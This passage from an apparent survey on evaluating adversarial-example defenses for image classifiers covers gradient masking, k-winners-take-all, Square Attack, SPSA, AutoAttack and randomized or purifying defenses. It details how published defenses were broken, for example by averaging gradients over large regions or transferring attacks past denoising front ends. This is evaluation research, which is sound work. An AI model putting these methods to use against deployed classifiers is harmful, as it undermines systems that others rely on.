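Both methods that need little compute failed as defenses. Adversarial logit pairing, which pairs each image with its adversarial version, did better. On CIFAR-10, a network trained with this method kept 10.7% accuracy under the strongest PGD attack, compared with 7.3% for the better of two networks with ordinary adversarial training. Mosbach and colleagues could not tell whether this gain was real or came from the distorted loss surface. They also tested a network that Kannan and colleagues had released for Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. Its accuracy was 31.8% under PGD with the usual settings and 3.6% under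 PGD with 400 steps and 100 starts.

### k-winners-take-all

Most defenses that mask gradients do so by accident. Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019), in *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, set out to do it on purpose. They replaced the ReLU activation function with one that keeps the $k$ largest outputs of a layer and sets the rest to zero:

$$\phi_k(y)_j = \begin{cases} y_j & \text{if } y_j \text{ is among the } k \text{ largest entries of } y,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

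In the strongest networks, $k$ was a tenth of the layer's size. Suppose a layer outputs (5, 3.01, 3.00, 1) and $k$ is 2. The activation keeps the two largest values and passes on (5, 3.01, 0, 0). If a tiny change to the image raises the third value to 3.02, the activation passes on (5, 0, 3.02, 0). The next layer multiplies the third value by different weights than the second, so its output jumps, and the jump can set off others in later layers. Between jumps the network is linear, and its gradient describes only the tiny linear piece that contains the image.

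Xiao and colleagues proved that in a wide enough layer these jumps are so dense that even a small change to the input almost always crosses one. Training still works because the jumps are sparse when the weights change and the input stays fixed. They also argued that approximating a component on the backward pass would fail, since the attacker would need an approximation in every layer and the errors would add up.

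On CIFAR-10, their adversarially trained ResNet-18 kept a robust accuracy of 50.7% under the strongest of their white-box attacks, compared with 43.6% for the same network with ReLU. They knew that a model with masked gradients often does worse against black-box attacks than against white-box ones, and reported that their networks did not show this. But all their black-box attacks were transfer attacks, including one from an independently trained copy of the network, and none queried the defended model to guide the search.

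Croce and Hein evaluated another k-winners-take-all network, a DenseNet-121, with ε = 0.031 on CIFAR-10. Its developers had reported a robust accuracy of 52.4%.

| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 79.28% |
| FAB-T | 79.28% |
| APGD-CE | 39.99% |
| Targeted APGD-DLR | 32.34% |
| Square Attack, 5,000 queries | 20.44% |
| All four combined (AutoAttack) | 18.50% |
| Square Attack, 10,000 queries and 10 restarts, on 500 images | 8.0% |

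FAB-T found no adversarial examples. It looks for the nearest class boundary by treating the network as linear around the current image, which is a very poor approximation for this model. The two versions of APGD did better than the attacks in the original evaluation but missed many adversarial examples that Square Attack found. Among the 28 CIFAR-10 models in Croce and Hein's main comparison under ℓ∞ attack, this model was the only one on which Square Attack was the strongest single attack.

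That same year, Tramèr and colleagues designed an attack specifically for this defense. They started with ordinary PGD on the ResNet-18 versions, using 400 steps instead of the original evaluation's 20 to 40. The loss fluctuated wildly instead of rising steadily, and PGD seemed to find adversarial examples by chance. They then plotted the margin along a random direction from a test image. Even over a distance of only 0.1% of the pixel range, the margin stayed almost constant, jumped, and stayed constant again.

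They therefore estimated the gradient over a much larger region. At each step, they evaluated the network at 20,000 points around the current image, drawn in opposite pairs from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 8/255, and took a PGD step along the smoothed gradient. This standard deviation equals the whole perturbation budget and is about 30 times the distance covered in their plot, so the jumps average out. Many of the points lie outside the allowed set, but only the final image has to stay within it. After 100 steps, or two million evaluations per image, robust accuracy was 0% for the ordinarily trained network and 0.16% for the adversarially trained one.

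Descriptions of this attack differ on whether it uses the model's exact gradients. The conference version describes a finite-difference estimate, which needs only the model's outputs, and Yao and colleagues accordingly call the attack NES. But the formula in the longer version, *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, averages exact gradients over the random points. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020), a study of black-box attacks on recent defenses, also treats it as a white-box attack with a special averaging technique.

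The formula is probably a misprint. It divides by the standard deviation, as the NES formula does, which would make no sense in a plain average of gradients. Averaging exact gradients would also miss the jumps. On the staircase function, for example, the exact gradient is zero between jumps, so any average of it is zero too. Tramèr and colleagues justify the attack by arguing that the gradients are valid only in a tiny region, so an attacker should query the model over a larger one. That argument also fits finite differences.

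At 0.16% robust accuracy, the adversarially trained network was far less robust than the same architecture with ReLU and ordinary adversarial training. The new activation made adversarial training less effective because it introduced many discontinuities into the network. The attack used in training could not find the adversarial examples, so the network never learned to resist them.

It is still unclear whether a better gradient attack would have been enough. Tramèr and colleagues left it as an exercise for the reader to find a smooth approximation of the activation that would let gradient descent succeed. Yao and colleagues removed NES from the available attacks and ran their automated search on the adversarially trained network at 8/255. It reached 2.31%, compared with 5.40% for AutoAttack. However, the search could still choose Square Attack, so the result doesn't show that gradients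 alone are enough.

The same study shows how long a reliable evaluation of this defense can take. At the smaller budget of 4/255, the adversarially trained network had a robust accuracy of 64.91% under AutoAttack and 63.56% under the search with its normal time limit. When Yao and colleagues allowed each attack 30 seconds per image, robust accuracy fell to 17.70%, and the evaluation took 38 hours instead of under three. AutoAttack's estimate was therefore at least 47 points too high, even though AutoAttack includes a run of Square Attack with 5,000 queries.

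### Post-averaging and a confidence-based detector

Andriushchenko and colleagues also broke post-averaging, a defense that classifies an image by averaging the network's outputs at random points on spheres around it. Its developers had measured robustness with PGD. At ε = 8/255, PGD left accuracy at 88.4% on CIFAR-10 and 76.1% on ImageNet. It hardly affected the ImageNet network, whose accuracy on unaltered images was 77.3%. Square Attack reduced accuracy to 15.8% on CIFAR-10 and 0.4% on ImageNet.

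If an attack at 8/255 lowers the accuracy of a network without adversarial training by only about one point, the result should arouse suspicion even before anyone runs a second attack. Andriushchenko and colleagues did not investigate why PGD failed or try a stronger gradient attack, so the size of the gap is little evidence of how hard the masking would have been to get around.

Gradient-free attacks made a smaller difference against a 2020 defense by Stutz and colleagues. Their classifier rejects inputs when its confidence is low, so an attacker has to find an input that it misclassifies with high confidence. Stutz and colleagues wrote a version of PGD that aims for high confidence, which left a robust accuracy of 36.9%. Adding black-box attacks lowered this to 31.6%. Yao and colleagues report that AutoAttack left 77.64% on the same defense. Neither AutoAttack's gradient attacks nor its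 version of Square Attack aims for high confidence, so the classifier would reject many of the misclassified inputs they find.

In their search, APGD with a margin loss on the probabilities and Square Attack with the DLR loss worked better together. A sequence of three attacks left 39.54%, and a sequence of eight left 26.87%, lower than the figure Stutz and colleagues reached with an attack designed for their own defense.

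## Models on which gradient-free attacks were simply weaker

The defenses that SPSA and Square Attack exposed all had some component or training method that spoiled the gradient. Ordinary adversarial training usually leaves the gradient usable, and gradient-free attacks find fewer adversarial examples than gradient attacks do on networks trained this way. Gradient-free attacks also did worse than gradient attacks against several defenses that turned out to have almost no robustness.

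### SPSA on adversarially trained networks

Uesato and colleagues tested several defenses in 2018, and adversarial training was the only one they did not expect to mislead a gradient attack. They still checked, because training against PGD might mask gradients more subtly than training against a one-step attack does, and SPSA might then find adversarial examples that PGD missed. They trained a CIFAR-10 network with the method of Mądry and colleagues and attacked 1,000 test images at ε = 8/255. The network's accuracy was 47% under PGD and 51% under SPSA.

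The network made errors on 53% of the images under PGD and 49% under SPSA. SPSA succeeded where PGD had failed on only two images (0.2%), so about 48.8% of the images fell to both attacks and about 4.2%, or roughly 42 images, fell to PGD alone. Counting an image as robust only if it survived both attacks would have lowered the robust accuracy from 47% to 46.8%.

A stronger network gave a similar result a year later. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues, 2019) showed that adversarial training can use unlabeled images. The training set for its best CIFAR-10 model, UAT++, included 200,000 images from a large web collection, with labels guessed by an ordinary classifier. PGD with 200 steps and 20 random starts reduced the model's accuracy to 61.1%. SPSA with 8,192 directions and 40 iterations, or about 655,000 queries per image, reduced it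 only to 64.9%.

On ImageNet, SPSA fell much further behind. *Towards Robust Image Classification Using Sequential Attention Models* (Zoran, Chrzanowski and colleagues, 2019) tested three adversarially trained networks, one of which examines an image in several steps and chooses where to look at each step. The attacker had a budget of 16/255 and had to produce a randomly chosen wrong class. SPSA with 4,096 directions and 100 iterations succeeded on 1.9% to 2.2% of 1,000 images, depending on the network. PGD succeeded on at least 3.8% with ten steps and on at least 24.9% with 1,000 steps.

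Zoran and colleagues cite the SPSA result as additional evidence that their network does not mask its gradients, although they concede that it is not very informative for comparing the three models. The result is also weak evidence about masking, because an attack that does worse than ten steps of PGD has little chance of finding adversarial examples that 1,000 steps missed, whether or not the gradients are sound.

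### Comparing the final loss image by image

Robust accuracy measures only whether an attack succeeded, so both papers by Uesato and colleagues also plot the final margin each attack reached on each image. Each dot is one image, with its margin after PGD on the horizontal axis and its margin after SPSA on the vertical axis. A dot on the diagonal means the two attacks did equally well, and a dot below it means SPSA reached a lower margin.

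The plot can reveal masking on images that neither attack breaks. Suppose PGD lowers an image's margin to 2.0 and SPSA lowers it to 0.5. The image counts as robust under both attacks, but its dot lies well below the diagonal, which shows that PGD stopped far from the lowest margin available. Many such dots would be a warning even if SPSA didn't break any additional images.

In both papers, most dots lie close to the diagonal and few lie far below it. In the plot for UAT++, the dots also bend upwards on the left, because SPSA stopped as soon as the margin fell below −3 while PGD carried on. The bend therefore doesn't reflect the strength of the attacks. The important part of the plot is near and above zero, where at least one attack failed or barely succeeded.

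The plot only compares two attacks, though, and both can be far from the true minimum. Uesato and colleagues also attacked UAT++ with MultiTargeted, a gradient attack that runs PGD separately towards each wrong class and keeps the best result. This reduced robust accuracy to 56.30%. PGD had therefore overstated the robustness of UAT++ by at least 4.8 percentage points, and SPSA by at least 8.6, even though the two attacks reached similar final margins on most images.

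They then looked at the loss around four images that MultiTargeted had broken and PGD had not. The surface was fairly smooth, but across much of the allowed set it sloped away from the adversarial example. SPSA cannot correct this. On a smooth surface, its estimate approaches the exact gradient as its noise falls, so it follows PGD more closely in the wrong direction. On some of the images where the two gradient attacks disagreed, the final loss also varied between random starts, which they describe as evidence of gradient masking.

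### The usual gap for Square Attack

Croce and Hein list the result of each attack in AutoAttack separately, so their results show how much weaker Square Attack was than the gradient-based attacks on many networks. Square Attack used a single run of 5,000 queries. The table shows results for UAT++, the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, and three networks that Engstrom and colleagues trained adversarially. Targeted APGD-DLR, which aims at nine wrong classes in turn, was the strongest single attack on all five.

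| Network | Budget | Unaltered images | Square Attack | Targeted APGD-DLR | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAT++, CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 86.46% | 66.37% | 56.27% | 56.03% |
| Mądry, CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 87.14% | 53.10% | 44.28% | 44.04% |
| Engstrom, CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 0.5 | 90.83% | 80.92% | 69.24% | 69.24% |
| Engstrom, ImageNet | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 63.4% | 46.8% | 27.7% | 27.6% |
| Engstrom, ImageNet | ℓ2, 3 | 55.3% | 46.6% | 28.3% | 28.3% |

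These gaps are typical. On the 15 CIFAR-10 networks that did best under AutoAttack at 8/255, Square Attack left robust accuracy 6.3 to 14.1 points higher than the full ensemble did, with a median of 9.1. On UAT++, Square Attack came within 1.5 points of SPSA using less than 1% as many queries.

The table also gives an upper limit on how many images Square Attack alone broke, because any such image is part of the difference between the last two columns. For the network of Mądry and colleagues, the difference is 0.24 points, so Square Attack alone broke at most 24 of the 10,000 test images. Across the 15 networks, the difference is at most 0.30 points, and on eight of them it is at most two images. It is zero on all five CIFAR-10 networks that Croce and Hein tested with an ℓ2 budget.

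In *RobustBlack*, Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) tested more recent models, using adversarially trained ImageNet networks from RobustBench, a public ranking of robust models based on AutoAttack. They attacked 5,000 images with perturbations of up to 4/255 and measured each attack's success rate, the share of images on which it changed the model's prediction. On the weakest network, a ResNet-18, AutoAttack succeeded on 50.53% of the images and Square Attack on 20.58%. On the strongest, a large transformer called Swin-L that ranked first on RobustBench, AutoAttack succeeded on 25.98% and Square Attack on 8.65%. Square Attack's success rate was therefore about two fifths of AutoAttack's on the ResNet-18 and a third on Swin-L. These totals do not show whether Square Attack broke any images that the gradient attacks had missed, or therefore whether it still lowers the measured robustness of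 leading models.

### Why the gap grows with image size

Square Attack found 79% of the adversarial examples that the whole ensemble found on the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, but only 46% of those it found on the ImageNet network with an ℓ∞ budget. Both runs had 5,000 queries, but the ImageNet images have 49 times as many pixels.

Square Attack uses each query only to check whether the margin fell. With 5,000 queries, it has to choose the signs of the changes to 3,072 pixel values in a CIFAR-10 image. In an ImageNet image there are 150,528 values, or about 30 per query. A gradient attack gets a separate derivative for every pixel value at every step, whatever the size of the image.

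The shrinking schedule makes this worse. By the end of AutoAttack's run, the squares are 4 × 4 pixels on CIFAR-10 but still 25 × 25 on ImageNet, so the attack runs out of queries before trying finer patterns. More queries would help, since robust accuracy on the adversarially trained ImageNet network that Yatsura and colleagues attacked was still falling between 500 and 5,000 queries. SPSA has a similar problem because its estimates get noisier as the number of pixels grows.

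A coarse perturbation is enough to fool an undefended network, even a large one, because the network's margins are small compared with how much a perturbation can lower them. Suppose an image has a margin of 1 and the best possible perturbation would lower it by 20. An attack that achieves 5% of that maximum already reaches the boundary. Adversarial training reduces the maximum. If the best perturbation lowers the margin by only 1.2, an attack has to achieve more than 83% of the maximum, and one that achieves 70% fails. The gap between Square Attack and the gradient attacks consists of images like this, which only a nearly optimal perturbation can push over the boundary. The gap is weak evidence of how the two kinds of attack would compare on a network with useless gradients.

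### Weak defenses that resisted Square Attack

Some defenses fail almost completely against gradient attacks but still look robust under Square Attack. One is JARN (Chan et al., 2020), which trains a classifier so that its gradient with respect to the input resembles a natural image. Another, from Mustafa et al. (2019), trains a network to keep its internal representations of different classes far apart. Three other defenses in Croce and Hein's study show a similar pattern. Pang et al. (2019) encouraged ensemble members to differ from one another, Pang et al. (2020) replaced the usual training loss, and Wang and Zhang (2019) perturbed both images and labels during training.

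| Defense on CIFAR-10 | Unaltered images | APGD-CE | Targeted APGD-DLR | Square Attack | AutoAttack | Published figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JARN | 93.79% | 2.06% | 0.53% | 71.43% | 0.26% | 15.5% |
| Mustafa | 89.16% | 8.16% | 1.13% | 33.91% | 0.28% | 32.32% |
| Pang, 2020 | 93.52% | 89.48% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% | 31.4% |
| Wang and Zhang | 92.82% | 69.62% | 29.73% | 66.77% | 26.93% | 66.9% |
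| Pang, 2019 | 93.44% | 0.18% | 0.01% | 88.55% | 0.00% | 30.4% |

The perturbation budget was 0.02 for the last row and 8/255 for the others. Croce and Hein retrained JARN with its developers' code, so their network may differ somewhat from the original.

JARN is the clearest case because nothing is wrong with its gradients. APGD with cross-entropy, run once for 100 steps, reduced its accuracy from 93.79% to 2.06%. Square Attack only reduced it to 71.43%, the highest accuracy that any of the 28 CIFAR-10 networks in the main ℓ∞ comparison kept against that attack. Under AutoAttack, only one of those networks had lower accuracy than JARN.

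Square Attack can also appear to confirm a published claim that is badly wrong. Mustafa and colleagues reported a robust accuracy of 32.32% for their network, and it had 33.91% under Square Attack. For Wang and Zhang's network, the reported and Square Attack figures differ by only 0.13 points, yet the true robust accuracy is at most 26.93%. Square Attack also does not reliably rank two versions of a defense correctly. Croce and Hein tested Pang and colleagues' 2019 defense with and without adversarial training. Under AutoAttack, one version had a robust accuracy of 1.02% and the other had 0%, but under Square Attack the first had 29.52% and the second had 88.55%.

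The network of Mustafa and colleagues also shows that a gradient-free attack can do worse even when gradients are masked. PGD needed huge steps to work well on it, but even with small steps it left only about half the robust accuracy that Square Attack did. On the 2020 network of Pang and colleagues, Square Attack did far better than APGD with cross-entropy, but APGD with the targeted DLR loss reduced the accuracy to zero, while Square Attack left it at 35.82%.

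Croce and Hein do not explain why Square Attack failed on these networks. It may have failed because the networks are vulnerable mainly to fine patterns. If a gradient has the same strength at every pixel but a random sign, most of the effects of a 4 × 4 square cancel, because the square changes all 16 pixels in a colour channel in the same direction. Even with the better of the two signs, the square achieves on average only about a fifth of what 16 correct signs would. Overlapping squares can build finer patterns, but this takes many queries. The ordinary networks on which Andriushchenko and colleagues developed the attack tend to have similar gradients at neighbouring pixels, and a new training method may change that. Nobody has tested this explanation on the networks in the table.

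Whatever the cause, a high score under a gradient-free attack is weak evidence of robustness on its own. It is only an upper bound on robust accuracy, and for JARN that bound was more than 71 points too high. The gradient attacks that exposed JARN's weakness are part of every standard evaluation, so it would have been hard to miss. Robustness is easier to overestimate when outsiders can only query a model, since they cannot run gradient attacks on it directly.

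### How close PGD comes to the worst case

Uesato and colleagues saw their results on adversarial training as support for the view that PGD is a nearly optimal attack on differentiable classifiers. They called the evidence "far from conclusive" but considered it one of several findings supporting this view. Mądry and colleagues had found that PGD reaches similar losses from many random starts. In 2017, Carlini and colleagues had used exact verification methods on small networks and found that PGD came close to the true optimum. SPSA uses a different kind of information, the change in loss over finite distances, and it hardly ever did better than PGD.

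The AutoAttack results strengthen this case, since Square Attack contributed at most a few dozen images out of 10,000 on the adversarially trained networks. One reason to expect this is that adversarial training only works if the attack used in training finds adversarial examples, so gradients were useful for at least much of the training of any network made robust this way. Uesato and colleagues point out that adversarial training would be impractical with SPSA, which they describe as orders of magnitude less efficient than gradient attacks.

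But PGD is near-optimal only to within a few percentage points, and gradient-free attacks were too weak to reveal the remaining gap. In *Guided Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses*, Sriramanan, Addepalli and colleagues (2020) attacked ten adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks with 100 steps of PGD and with better gradient attacks. The strongest of these lowered robust accuracy 2.3 to 6.1 points further than PGD did. On one network by Engstrom and colleagues, robust accuracy fell from 53.49% to 49.41%. On a network from the same source, Croce and Hein measured 58.12% under Square Attack and 49.25% under AutoAttack.

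The improvement comes from where the attack heads at the start. Sriramanan and colleagues argue that the first gradient steps on cross-entropy can lead towards a class whose boundary is out of reach, although another class has a boundary inside the allowed set. Their attack maximizes

$$L = -p_y(x') + \max_{j\ne y} p_j(x') + \lambda\,\|p(x')-p(x)\|_2^2,$$

where $p(x')$ is the vector of class probabilities for the perturbed image and $p(x)$ the one for the original. The first two terms are the margin, computed on probabilities and with its sign reversed. The third rewards any change in the probabilities and gives more weight to classes that have already moved a lot. The attack lowers λ to zero along the way, so that it ends on the margin alone. In effect, the extra term smooths the surface early on, which is also what SPSA does, but without the noise of random directions.

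The strongest version attacks each of the five most likely wrong classes separately, much as MultiTargeted does. On these networks, trying more classes and choosing a better loss lowered robust accuracy by several points, while replacing the gradient with queries lowered it by almost nothing. Plain PGD is therefore likely to overestimate robust accuracy by a few points even on a well-behaved network, and the failure of SPSA or Square Attack to improve on it does not rule this out.

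## How a defense can mislead gradient-free attacks as well

Several published models looked far more robust under gradient-free attacks than they were. Andriushchenko and colleagues write in their abstract that Square Attack does not rely on local gradient information and therefore "is not affected by gradient masking". Gomes (2022), in *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, makes the same claim about all attacks that only query the model. The claim is true in the narrow sense that a bad gradient can't mislead an attack that never computes one. But Square Attack depends on the model's scores, which can also be misleading.

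### Random search on noisy outputs

Some defenses add randomness when they classify an image, so the same image gets a slightly different score each time. Square Attack keeps a change only if the margin falls below the lowest value recorded so far. Against these defenses, that lowest value is partly due to chance.

Suppose an image has a true margin of 1.0, and every query returns the true margin plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.2. The attacker tries 100 changes that don't affect the true margin. The lowest of 100 such readings is typically about 2.5 standard deviations below the average, or about 0.5. If the attacker then finds a change that lowers the true margin to 0.9, the attack accepts it only if its reading is below 0.5. That is two standard deviations below 0.9, so it happens about 2% of the time. Without noise, the attack would always accept the change.

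Noise can also end the attack too early. If the true margin is 0.4, a single query has about a 2% chance of returning a negative value, and the chance of at least one in 100 queries is about 90%. The attack then stops and counts a success on an image that the model classifies correctly 98% of the time. An evaluator therefore has to classify the final images again. Croce and Hein did so five times for each randomized model and averaged the results.

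Gradient estimation has a similar problem, because it divides the difference between two noisy readings by a small width. With the same noise, two readings differ by about 0.28 by chance. SPSA with δ = 0.01 divides this difference by 0.02, which gives a spurious slope of about 14. If the best perturbation of size 8/255 would lower the margin of a CIFAR-10 image by 1, the real slope along a random direction is only about 0.7.

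The usual remedy is to query each image several times and average the scores. Averaging 20 readings reduces the standard deviation from 0.2 to about 0.045. In the first example, the record after 100 useless changes would then be about 0.89, and the attack would accept the real improvement about 40% of the time. But each proposal would take 20 queries. Croce and Hein used this version of Square Attack on randomized models, with 1,000 proposals instead of the standard 5,000, which still took four times as many queries. On a randomized ensemble of residual networks by Wang, Shi and Osher, this attack reduced accuracy only from 82.39% to 78.61%, while APGD with cross-entropy and averaged gradients reduced it to 48.81%.

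Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, use noise deliberately to protect models that outsiders can only query. Their defense adds fresh Gaussian noise to every image before classifying it. They prove that the noise reverses an attacker's comparison of two images with a probability of at most

$$\frac{2L_0\,\nu\sqrt d}{|h|}.$$

Here ν is the size of the noise, $d$ is the number of pixel values, $h$ is the true difference between the two margins, and $L_0$ limits how fast the margin can change as the image changes. Qin and colleagues read this as showing that the defense works better when its noise is large compared with the attacker's changes. But the formula gives only an upper limit on the errors, so it proves that noise does little harm to an attacker whose changes alter the margin a lot, but not that noise stops an attack.

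Their experiments are better evidence. They gave each attack 10,000 queries per image and a budget of ε = 0.05, and added noise with a standard deviation of 0.02. On CIFAR-10, Square Attack failed on 30.1% of images without averaging, 16.2% when it averaged five queries at a time, and 12.1% when it averaged ten, with the same total number of queries. Averaging helped NES less. Its failure rate fell from 48.4% to 44.3% on CIFAR-10 but rose from 76.2% to 78.1% on ImageNet, probably because averaging left it with too few steps.

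Even unlimited averaging would give the mean margin over all noisy versions of the image, not the original margin. This mean is a smoothed loss like the one NES follows.

### Models that clean the image first

Croce and Hein found a very large gap between the robust accuracies measured by Square Attack and by the full AutoAttack ensemble on randomized models. The models are joint energy-based models (JEMs), which Grathwohl, Wang and colleagues trained both to classify images and to estimate how probable an image is (*Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, 2019). Before classifying an image, a JEM can move it towards more probable images by taking a few gradient steps with a little random noise added to each. The number in the model's name is the number of these steps. The table shows robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255.

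| Model | Unaltered images | APGD-CE | Square Attack | AutoAttack | Published figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JEM-0 | 92.82% | 7.19% | 73.12% | 6.36% | 19.8% |
| JEM-1 | 92.31% | 9.15% | 79.25% | 8.15% | 41.8% |
| JEM-10 | 90.99% | 11.69% | 79.32% | 9.92% | 47.6% |

The experiment doesn't support noise as the explanation for Square Attack's failure. Croce and Hein ran the attack only on JEM-0, where randomness has little influence, and without averaging. They then reused the resulting images on JEM-1 and JEM-10. On JEM-0, robust accuracy was already 67 points higher under Square Attack than under AutoAttack. The extra steps in JEM-10 raised robust accuracy under Square Attack by only about six points, and that increase reflects how many of the reused images no longer fooled the model. JEM-0, like JARN, which also stayed above 70% under Square Attack, seems vulnerable mainly to perturbations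 that random squares rarely produce.

Grathwohl and colleagues ran gradient-free attacks to check that their models had not defeated PGD through vanishing gradients. They used the boundary attack, which needs only the model's decisions, and the pointwise attack, a brute-force search. Both did worse than PGD on 300 test images, so Grathwohl and colleagues concluded that the gradients were usable. They were right, since gradient attacks later broke the models. But the check did not reveal that their PGD figures were far too high. For JEM-10, the robust accuracy estimated from their results was 47.6%, nearly five times the accuracy under AutoAttack.

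Diffusion purification uses the same idea with a stronger generative model. It adds noise to an image and then runs a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise in many small steps, with the aim of removing the adversarial perturbation along with the noise. According to *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025), the original paper on DiffPure, an influential version of this defense, reported 70.64% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack.

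Later researchers found that this kind of test was too weak. One cause was that DiffPure's evaluation approximated the gradient with the adjoint method, which solves a second equation backwards through the denoising process. *NADD* (2026) points to earlier evidence that this method can overstate robust accuracy. Randomness was another cause. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) cites several studies which found that AutoAttack overestimates the robustness of diffusion defenses. Its own main test uses 200 steps of PGD with exact gradients, averaged over 20 random runs at every step, and it keeps AutoAttack only for comparison with adversarially trained networks.

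*Keep It Real* (2025) shows on small samples how much the choice of gradient matters. The paper first trained a second network to imitate the purifier on the backward pass. At 8/255, this attack left 69% accuracy on 100 images, which the paper took as a sign that the imitation gave no useful gradients. An earlier attack by other researchers had left 42.15% at 4/255. The paper then attacked a weaker purifier with only nine diffusion steps, using 64 images that the model classified correctly. Between steps 50 and 100 of PGD, accuracy averaged 28.1%, or 19.9% after counting the images that the model had misclassified from the start. The attack ran for two days on two high-end graphics processors, or about 1.5 processor hours per image.

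Gradient attacks are the stronger tests here, partly because every query means running the whole purifier. The averaged version of Square Attack would do this 20,000 times per image. PGD with 200 steps and 20 random runs per step needs only 4,000 gradients, and each one contains a derivative for every pixel value. SPSA did break PixelDefend, an earlier purifier, but that system had no such randomness.

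### A front end and a random choice of models

Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024), in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, separate the effects of gradient masking and randomness more clearly. They froze the weights of an ordinary classifier and put a small denoising network in front of it. This front end is convolutional, with a skip connection that passes the input image straight to the output, so it only has to learn a correction. They trained it on PGD examples for at most one pass through the training data, with a learning rate of around one millionth. The trained front end barely changes the image. Every component has a derivative, and nothing in the design suggests gradient masking.

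The CIFAR-10 tests used 500 images and ε = 8/255, and the 99% confidence intervals extend up to six percentage points on either side. "Finite-difference PGD" estimates the gradient by changing random groups of pixels together. The bypassing attack is a version of Athalye and colleagues' workaround, which computes the gradient as if the front end did nothing.

| ResNet-18 models | Unaltered images | PGD | Gradient attacks from AutoAttack | Square Attack | Finite-difference PGD | Bypassing attack |
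|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One classifier | 91% | 0% | not run | 1% | 3% | not run |
| One classifier with front end | 91% | 88% | 75% | 1% | 5% | 0% |
| Random choice of three classifiers | 92% | 2% | not run | 76% | 66% | not run |
| Random choice of three, each with front end | 91% | 89% | 70% (with Square Attack) | 74% | 64% | 3% |

The gradient-free check worked as intended on one model with a front end that hardly changes the image. PGD with 50 steps and five starts left accuracy almost unchanged, and APGD and FAB-T together still left 75%. Square Attack reduced it to 1%, the same as without the front end. Because the image hardly changes, the scores stay nearly the same, and random search works as it does on any undefended network.

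Boytsov and colleagues checked the gradients of a larger ResNet-152 on three datasets for numerical faults and found none. No gradient was infinite or undefined, and only 10% to 30% of the values were smaller than 0.01 in size. Models with a front end had more extreme gradient values, sometimes by a factor of 10 or 100, but their gradients had not vanished. Checking for zero gradients, which exposes over-large logits, would therefore not have revealed a problem here.

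Then they trained three such models and had the system pick one at random for every query and every gradient. Accuracy under Square Attack rose from 1% to 74%. The random choice caused the increase, since a random choice among three plain classifiers gave 76%, even though PGD reduced that ensemble to 2%. The front ends were enough to defeat PGD, so the full system defeated both attacks, but an attack that ignored the front ends reduced its accuracy to 3%.

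Random search may fail here because of its acceptance rule, though Boytsov and colleagues don't analyse the cause. Suppose the three models have margins of 1.0, 1.0 and 0.3 on an image. As soon as a query goes to the third model, the attack records 0.3 as its best score. After that, it accepts a change only if the model that answers has a margin below 0.3, which usually happens only with the third model. The attack therefore makes progress against one model, and each proposal has only a one-in-three chance of being tested on it. Even if the attack fools that model, the image may not fool the other two. PGD doesn't compare scores, so switching models doesn't cause this problem. Boytsov and colleagues found that a perturbation computed from models with the same architecture worked on all of them.

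Their ImageNet results support the view that the random choice causes the failure. A random choice among three plain ResNet-18 classifiers had an accuracy of 2% under Square Attack, the same as a single one. The other figures for the single network and the ensemble were also identical, so the three members were probably copies of the same pretrained network, and choosing between them had no effect. When each member had its own separately trained front end, the ensemble's accuracy under Square Attack was 48%.

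The largest error came from an adversarially trained classifier. Boytsov and colleagues trained it on perturbations of up to 2/255, added front ends and attacked the result at 8/255. A single model had 95.2% accuracy on unaltered images and 92.4% after all of AutoAttack's gradient attacks. Adding Square Attack reduced accuracy to 41.0%. A transfer attack, which ran APGD on the classifier without the front end and used the resulting images on the full model, reduced it to 15.2%. A random ensemble of three such models had 90.8% accuracy (±2.5 points) after AutoAttack, including Square Attack, and 18.2% after the transfer attack. AutoAttack therefore overstated the ensemble's robust accuracy by more than 70 points.

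Attacks that average gradients can work against random ensembles whose gradients are sound. To show this, Boytsov and colleagues built ensembles from three different architectures without front ends. After training at 2/255, the members had an average accuracy of 30% under PGD. The ensemble's accuracy was 64% under PGD without averaging, because each gradient came from only one member. It was 29% under AutoAttack's version for randomized models, which averages gradients.

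An evaluator can create a random ensemble by accident. Many networks contain dropout, which switches off random units during training. If the evaluator forgets to take the model out of training mode, dropout stays on during the test, and every query goes to a slightly different network. Square Attack may then look weak on a model that has no defense.

### Scores altered for attackers

Random noise defense changes the scores as a side effect of changing the image. Other defenses leave the classifier unchanged and alter only the scores it returns. *Adversarial Attack on Attackers* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2022) does this by adjusting the scores so that the loss still follows its overall trend but slopes the wrong way over short distances.

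A simplified version shows the effect on random search. Suppose the defense divides the scale of margins into intervals of length 1 and reverses the order within each interval, so that a true margin of 2.9 comes back as 2.1. If an attacker at 2.9 finds a change that lowers the true margin to 2.8, the returned margin rises from 2.1 to 2.2, and the attacker rejects the change. A change that raises the true margin to 2.95 comes back as 2.05, so the attacker accepts it. The search drifts to the top of the interval, and after that only a change that lowers the true margin by about a whole unit in one step looks like an improvement. Averaging the scores doesn't help because they aren't random.

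Gradient Confusion, which Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026) proposed in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, computes the distortion from the network itself. For each query, it uses the network's own derivatives to find probabilities whose apparent loss gradient points as far as possible from the true one:

$$\min_{\tilde y}\; \big\langle \nabla_x f(x),\, \nabla_x \tilde f(x)\big\rangle \quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\hat y-\tilde y\|_1 \le \xi.$$

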